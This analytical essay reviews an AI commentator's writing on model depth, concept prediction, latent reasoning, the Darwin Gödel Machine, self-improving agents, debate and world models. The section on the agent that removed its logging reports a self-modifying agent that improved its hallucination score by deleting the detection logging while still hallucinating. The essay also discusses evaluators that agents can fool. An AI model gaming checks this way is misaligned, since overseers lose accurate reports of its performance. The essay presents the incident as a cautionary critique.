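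The late layers could still be doing something subtle but essential, so the researchers also trained linear maps to predict the internal state of a deep model from that of a shallower one. If the deep model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of them should have had no good match in the shallow model. Instead, layers matched best at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model. The deeper model seemed to be doing the same work in smaller steps, which the researchers suggested might help explain the diminishing returns from scale.

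*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. This explanation at least has the right mathematical form, since averaging n independent estimates divides the expected squared error by n. The paper calls this use of depth inefficient but robust. The explanation would also mean that extra layers keep helping.

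Researchers disagree somewhat about how far these findings apply. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* that claims about useless deep layers typically come from narrow evaluations. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* reports that models use their layers differently when working as agents on research, coding and data tables than when answering a single question. Evidence from single questions may therefore be a poor guide to how models use their layers in the work people now give them.

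### Predicting concepts

Sapunov makes stronger claims in his threads on X than in his essays, and software may have helped write the threads. In one from February 2026, he claimed that a method called next-concept prediction matched GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of models, with 37% fewer parameters or 24% fewer training tokens.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, trained a language model, ConceptLM, to predict the next "concept" as well as the next token. ConceptLM averages the vectors for each group of four tokens, and extra layers predict the average for the next group. The model adds this prediction to the token vectors, so it uses a forecast of the upcoming text when choosing each token. Each "concept" is thus a summary of four consecutive tokens, which may not correspond to anything a person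 would call a concept.

ConceptLM builds its forecasts from a learned vocabulary. It cuts each vector into segments and keeps a list of 64 possible entries for each. With twelve segments, this allows 64^12, or about 5 × 10^21, combinations.

The thread's two figures are in the paper, but they come only from the GPT-2 experiments. The largest GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens, or about five tokens per parameter, compared with about twenty for DeepMind's Chinchilla. With so little data, a model gains little from being larger. Nearly doubling the standard model, from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion, lowered its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) only from 16.0 to 15.0. Under these conditions, matching even a small improvement by enlarging the model takes many more parameters, so the 37% is less impressive than it sounds.

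The Pythia models were trained on far more text, 300 billion tokens, but the largest had only 410 million parameters. The average gain on nine tests shrank from 3.6 percentage points for the smallest Pythia model to 0.8 for the largest. Liu and colleagues also added concept layers to an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its average score was 47.6%, against 47.5% for the same model with the same further training and no concept layers. They pointed out that new layers are hard to fit into a finished network, so this was not a fair trial of the method at that size, but nobody had shown a substantial gain at that size either.

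An earlier design without the concept vocabulary did almost as well as ConceptLM, averaging 45.0% against 45.1% at the largest GPT-2 size, so most of the benefit apparently comes from looking further ahead. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* describes a related method that takes its concepts from a separate tool, which picks out features in a trained model's internal activity. The paper reports that models trained this way also learn more from the same amount of text. The general idea is promising, but these experiments don't show that it would save 37% of a modern model.

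### Reasoning without words

A thread in April 2026 discussed latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate steps forward as vectors instead of writing them out. The usual argument for it, as *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* explains, is that a model that writes out its steps has to reduce a rich internal state to a single token after each pass, and many of those tokens are words like "the" and "is" that do nothing to solve the problem.

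Researchers at Meta tested the idea fairly directly with Coconut, a system that feeds the model's last internal state back in as its next input. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that on a test with a large set of options, Coconut was 97% accurate and used about a third as many tokens as a model that reasoned in words, which was 77.5% accurate. One explanation is that a vector can keep several possibilities open, while a written sentence usually commits the model to one.

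On elementary mathematics Coconut again used about a third as many tokens, but its accuracy was 34%, compared with 43% for its competitor. Shibo Hao, who led the work, suspected that Coconut would have done better if it had been trained with latent reasoning from the start, rather than adapted from a standard model. That is plausible, and similar to the defence of ConceptLM. Both methods may deserve a trial at full scale, but until they get one, the evidence that words limit large models comes from small experiments with conflicting results. A model that reasons in vectors also leaves no readable record of how it reached its answer.

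### "The Topological Trouble With Transformers"

The June 2026 thread was about a paper that returns to Sapunov's argument from fixed depth. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, were concerned with state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date picture of a changing situation. They wrote the task as

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

where s_t is the state after step t and x_t is the new information. In a transformer, information moves only upwards within a pass. If each new state depends on the one before, it has to sit in a higher layer, and after enough steps the model runs out of layers. The state is also out of reach of the lower layers when they process the next token.

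In one of their examples, a version of Google's Gemini 3 had to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer "higher" or "lower" to each guess. It answered "lower" to 60 and 41, then "higher" to 70, and no number fits all three answers. A version that reasoned before answering did choose a number, 42, but replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

The second failure doesn't fit the paper's explanation well. The model had written 42 down where it could read it, so it hadn't run out of layers, but it still didn't use the number. Mozer and colleagues also acknowledged that newer models are much less likely to confuse a river bank with a financial one, another of their examples.

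The depth limit is real, but researchers have proved that for some kinds of state tracking, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This is because a network can combine updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A million updates would take about twenty rounds. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

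Mozer and colleagues accept that a model can get around the limit by writing out its thoughts, but they consider this inefficient and a "cop out" for inferences that people make without thinking. In the reading-group slides *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Matsutani (2026) describes their work as a position paper with no experiments or theory of its own. The paper makes a reasonable case for trying recurrent designs, but it doesn't show that standard models have stopped improving.

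Running the same layers several times, as many looped transformers do, does not solve the problem of tracking state, because the state still moves upwards at each step. Full recurrence solves it, but the model must then process its training text in order, whereas a transformer can process all the positions at once. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists parallelism among the things researchers had to get right before performance began to improve smoothly with size. A recurrent model that tracks state perfectly could still perform worse than a transformer that processes far more text on the same chips.

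### Large models catch up on ARC-AGI

HRM and TRM attracted so much attention partly because large models did badly on ARC-AGI at the time. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3, while the HRM and TRM papers report 5% and 8% on the same test. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

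These results show that general language models can do this kind of reasoning, contrary to the strongest reading of the small-model papers. They don't show that size alone made the difference, because higher scores could also come from better training or longer reasoning. Like HRM, a model that reasons at length before answering repeats its computation many times, though it does so in words. Sapunov's interest in recurrence and adaptive computation has therefore held up better than the idea that small networks would overtake large ones.

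Small networks may still have an advantage in efficiency. ARC Prize spent $1.48 per task on HRM, including training. In June 2026, Sapunov published an automatic review on ArXivIQ, *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sapunov, 2026), of a new version of TRM. TRM can get stuck on a wrong answer and repeat the same mistake however long it runs. The new version addresses this by adding random noise to its working notes, running many attempts in parallel and choosing among them with a scoring component that TRM already had. It needs no retraining. According to the review, networks of 5 to 7 million parameters beat leading language models on certain logic puzzles at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost.

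That comparison leaves out the cost of training a separate network for each kind of puzzle. A language model costs far more to train, but that cost also covers everything else it can do. The small network could be better value for a company with millions of similar scheduling problems, but it would be little use to someone whose next problem is of a new kind.

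## Self-improving agents and world models, 2024 to 2026

Some researchers leave the neural network unchanged and let an agent rewrite the software around it. The main example in Sapunov's reviews is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Sapunov reviewed the paper on 1 June 2025.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed the DGM with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, called the need for a proof impractical in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. Nobody knows how to prove that an edit to a program built around a language model will make it solve more problems, so the DGM makes the edit and tests the result.

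### How the DGM rewrites itself

The first agent is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The DGM keeps this agent and its working descendants in an archive. In each cycle, it picks parents from the archive, favouring those with high benchmark scores and those with few children. It may therefore pick a middling agent with no children over a top scorer with many.

The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a change to fix a weakness or add a feature. The DGM turns the proposal into a coding task, which the parent carries out on its own code to produce a child agent. The DGM then tests the child on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it works.

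A child agent can be kept even if it doesn't score higher than its parent, because some changes lower the score at first but make a later improvement possible. A system that always built on its best agent would lose those changes.

According to Gonzo ML's *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the DGM raised its success rate from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves finer file-editing tools and a way to summarise their earlier work when it grew too long. They also started to try a problem several times and have another model judge the attempts. These are sensible changes that a human engineer might have made, and they also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model.

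Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations. In the first, a fixed agent made all the changes, so getting better at coding didn't make the system better at improving itself. Progress was much slower or stopped. In the second, the system had no archive and always built on its latest version, and it also made little progress. The results suggest that self-reference and the archive both matter.

### What Sapunov added

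Sapunov's most useful criticism was that the paper gave no error bars or significance tests, although it acknowledged that language models make the scores noisy. The rise from 20% to 50% is probably too large to be luck, but smaller differences could be. The score on a 50-task subset of Polyglot rose to 38.0%, about seven points above the result on the full set. That gap is about one standard error for a 50-task sample. Picking the best of many agents also favours those that got lucky on the test.

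Repeated runs would help, but Sapunov reported that one run of the DGM on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. He contrasted this with about $15 for the earlier Gödel Agent, while noting that the tasks were different. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues aimed to build an agent that improves itself without a fixed optimisation procedure. The DGM can't change how it picks parents or manages its archive, whereas the Gödel Agent could in principle rewrite even its own learning method. Sapunov asked how a single agent could close the gap with a whole population. It's a good question, because a single agent that makes a bad change has no other lineages to fall back on.

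Sapunov also compared the DGM with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves code to solve problems set by its users. The DGM instead improves the agent that solves the problems. He added that AlphaEvolve leaves much of the "intelligence" to its language model. The same is true of the DGM, whose language model writes every edit.

That model's parameters never change, which limits how good the agents can become. This is probably the most important limitation in the review, but Sapunov lists it among those already discussed in the paper, so he shouldn't get credit for it.

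It's also unclear how much of the review's enthusiasm is his own. He described Gonzo ML as "fully manual", and that description covers this review, but much of the prose is smooth and impersonal, quite unlike the October review of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The safest evidence of his own views is in a few personal asides, such as his remark that he finds Sakana the most interesting laboratory in Asia.

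### The agent that removed its logging

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get an agent to hallucinate less. One agent improved its score by removing the logging output used to detect hallucinations, but it still hallucinated. Sapunov called this a reminder of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people or programs optimise for it.

This is a serious problem for the DGM because it relies on tests to determine whether a change was good. An agent that can edit the code behind a measurement can raise its score without improving. Preventing the agent from changing the measurement would have blocked this particular trick, but an agent might still find a way to pass a badly designed test.

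Sapunov praised the researchers for reporting the incident. He also noted that an agent's code may become harder to understand as the agent keeps modifying itself. The remedies in the review, such as directing self-improvement towards interpretability or building in written principles from the start, are the researchers' plans for future work. Sapunov doesn't say whether he thinks they would be enough.

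### How large a step?

Sapunov concluded that the DGM brings us "a tangible step closer" to systems that "truly learn to learn and build upon their own discoveries." The second half of that claim is fairly well supported, since later agents built on earlier changes and the version with a fixed improver did worse.

The claim that the DGM can "learn to learn" is more doubtful. If it were getting better at improving itself, each round of changes should make the next one easier, at least for a while. A rising benchmark score doesn't show this, because the score could rise even if each gain took more work than the last. The language model also learned nothing. The DGM is good evidence that software can do some of the work of designing agents, but only weak evidence that this process could keep accelerating or lead to general intelligence.

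Sapunov linked the DGM to AI-generating algorithms, Clune's name for the idea that AI systems should discover better AI themselves. He said he had given a talk on them "in my previous life", so his interest in them predates the DGM. No recording or slides of the talk have been found. Clune's original proposal had three parts: searching for network architectures, searching for learning algorithms, and generating environments to learn in. The DGM searches for better agent software, which is closest to the first part, and leaves out the other two.

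The review also points readers to a Gonzo ML post on a 2024 position paper about open-endedness. In Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system is open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The two conditions are roughly:

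- Novelty: for any t and any T after t, there is some later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

An observer who stops watching the system will find its later products harder and harder to predict (novelty), but one who keeps watching will get better at predicting them (learnability). A clock fails the novelty condition, and a stream of random digits fails the learnability condition because studying more of them never helps. Learnability also depends on the observer. In notes on the paper, domrigby (2025) pointed out that a mouse may be unable to learn something a human can.

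Hughes and colleagues argued that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that researchers already had the ingredients for a system that is open-ended to a human observer. Their definition of open-endedness makes the argument more precise, but a system might make discoveries that no human could follow. It would then fail the definition's learnability condition for human observers, even though most people would consider it superhuman.

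The DGM's "open-ended exploration" falls well short of this definition. It pursues many lines of development, but nobody has shown that it would produce novelty forever, and its progress could end once it has solved its fixed set of coding problems. Sapunov called the DGM's emphasis on open-ended evolution "particularly impactful". His post on the position paper is inaccessible, so it's unclear whether he accepts the paper's claim about superhuman AI.

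### Self-improving agents since the DGM

Later researchers worked on two of the DGM's fixed parts, its improvement procedure and its test. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes improvements into one program that the system can edit in full. ArXivIQ covered the paper in March 2026.

The change matters most outside coding. The DGM improves itself by writing code, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. But an agent that learns to review scientific papers won't necessarily get better at improving itself. The researchers let the improvement procedure develop too, so they no longer had to assume that the two skills go together. They reported gains in coding, paper review, designing rewards for robots and grading olympiad mathematics.

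Fixed tests remained a problem. According to the University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), self-improving systems tend to get better for a while and then level off, at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well its developers measure improvement. Once an agent passes every test, the tests can't be used to select a better version, even if the agent still writes poor code.

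In July 2026 Cambridge researchers proposed the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator evolves along with the agent and the test gets harder as the agent improves (University of Cambridge, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, 2026). Sapunov's DGM review listed a similar idea, changing the tasks along with the agent, among the paper's ideas for future work.

A test that changes with the agent removes one limit on improvement but makes progress harder to judge. If both the agent and the evaluator change, a higher score may mean that the agent improved or that the evaluator became easier to satisfy. The logging incident is a reason to worry about the second possibility. Developers would still need an outside check that neither the agent nor the evaluator can alter, and that check could have its own faults.

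Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that in February OpenAI had declared the benchmark of that name no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The DGM was tested on a subset of this benchmark. Its gain is still meaningful because the first and last agents used the same frozen model and faced the same faulty tests, but the 50% score is a much poorer guide to how well the final agent would handle unfamiliar software.

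### When agents debate

The DGM's agents compete for a place in an archive, but agents can also work on one answer together. Sapunov posted a thread in May 2026 about Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, a paper on what happens when several language models debate a question. It uses a model of how opinions spread in human groups, which in a simple form is

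b_i(t+1) = γ_i b_i(0) + (1 − γ_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

Here b_i(t) is the probability agent i gives to an answer after t rounds, γ_i is its stubbornness, and w_ij is the weight it gives to agent j's current opinion. Suppose an agent starts 80% sure of an answer and gives weight only to the other agents, whose opinions average 20%. With a stubbornness of 0.9 it moves to 74%, and with 0.1 it drops to 26%.

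Bause and colleagues found that agents' stubbornness and influence in a debate change from one question to the next. A debate therefore resembles a mixture of experts, but without a separate router. Each agent's influence depends instead on the conversation, and confident agents tend to gain more. If the confident agents are usually right, the group can do better than any single member.

The measured benefit of debate was small. ArXivIQ's review, *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, gives results for GPT-5.4 Mini on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Debate scored 82.7%, compared with 80.4% for a plain average of the agents' first opinions and 82.1% for a weighted average with the same weights for every question. The comparison with fixed weights matters most, because only debate can shift influence to suit the question, but each figure has a margin of 1.3 points, so that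 0.6-point gain could easily be chance.

Debate can also make results worse. An agent that is confidently wrong may persuade the others, and agents with the same bias may treat their agreement as independent confirmation. The paper therefore supports the claim that debate helps when more competent agents have more influence, but not that adding agents reliably makes the group more intelligent. The same concern applies to the DGM's use of another model to judge its solutions, since models with similar training may miss the same mistakes.

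### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, which lets a program compare possible actions before it takes one. Sapunov explained his interest in world models in Gonzo ML's *Intuitive Physics Emergence in V-JEPA*, an undated essay on a family of video models from Meta. He noted that AI systems that beat people at language or mathematics can still be helpless at things a cat does easily. Animals seem to know that objects don't vanish or pass through walls without learning it from text.

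V-JEPA learns from video with parts of the picture hidden. An encoder turns the visible parts into vectors, and a predictor uses them to predict the vectors for the hidden parts. Training reduces the difference between these predictions and the vectors that a second encoder computes from the full video. Sapunov saw an advantage in predicting vectors instead of pixels, because a scene can continue in many ways that differ only in unimportant detail, such as the exact positions of a tree's leaves.

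If V-JEPA's encoder gave every video the same vector, the prediction would always be perfect and the model would learn nothing. The separate predictor and a second encoder, which is a slowly updated average of the first, help prevent this.

Researchers at Meta tested V-JEPA with pairs of videos, one of them physically impossible. They took the video with the higher prediction error, or "surprise", as the model's choice of the impossible one. V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks overall. It did well on tests of whether objects persist when hidden and keep their shape, but was not significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro and another language model that accepts video did little better than untrained networks.

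Sapunov wrote that the comparison didn't show the language models were incapable of learning such tasks, and he wanted to see results for newer models. The language models also presumably had to answer in words, while the researchers could read V-JEPA's prediction error directly, so part of the gap may come from how they ran the test.

Sapunov's main reservation was that V-JEPA is a passive observer. He suggested that an agent may need to act on the world to learn how objects interact, and wondered whether anyone had combined V-JEPA with Dreamer, a system that learns to act by practising inside its own world model.

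V-JEPA 2 made some progress towards this. Meta trained it on about a million hours of internet video, then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on a small amount of robot data. The predictor takes the current scene and an action and predicts the result. To move a cup, the robot gets a photo of the cup in its final position. It simulates various movements, makes the most promising one, checks where things are and plans again, as described in The Decoder's *Meta's latest model highlights the challenge AI faces in long-term planning*.

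V-JEPA 2 gets most of its knowledge from easily collected video and needs robot data only to connect that knowledge to actions. But the robot still learns from recordings rather than from its own experiments, so the model doesn't fully resolve Sapunov's objection.

V-JEPA 2 also did poorly on IntPhys 2, a newer test with pairs of possible and impossible videos. The Decoder reported that people spot the impossible ones at once, but V-JEPA 2 and other leading models scored barely above chance. V-JEPA had matched or beaten human volunteers on a similar older test, though Sapunov noted that the paper had little information about those volunteers. The newer result suggests that V-JEPA learned some regularities in the videos it was trained on, but that its understanding of physics was much less general than a person's.

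In August 2025, Sapunov published an essay on V-JEPA 2 subtitled "From Internet Video to Robot Control via Self-Supervised Learning". The rest of the essay is inaccessible, so his opinion of the robot work is unknown.

V-JEPA 2.1 followed in March 2026 and addressed a different weakness. Earlier versions were good at recognising motion and the overall action in a scene but worse at fine detail, according to TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026). A robot needs both, because recognising that someone is pouring tea isn't enough to locate the handle of the cup. No signed text shows what Sapunov thinks of this version.

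### AGI timelines and risk

Searches in English and Russian found no statement by Sapunov about when he expects AGI or how likely he thinks advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. His "tangible step" remark gives no date and doesn't mention AGI. His safety comments in the DGM review are about faults in a particular system, such as code that nobody can follow and tests that an agent can fool. He may have said more on Telegram, where many posts are hard to reach, so his silence elsewhere doesn't show that he is unconcerned.
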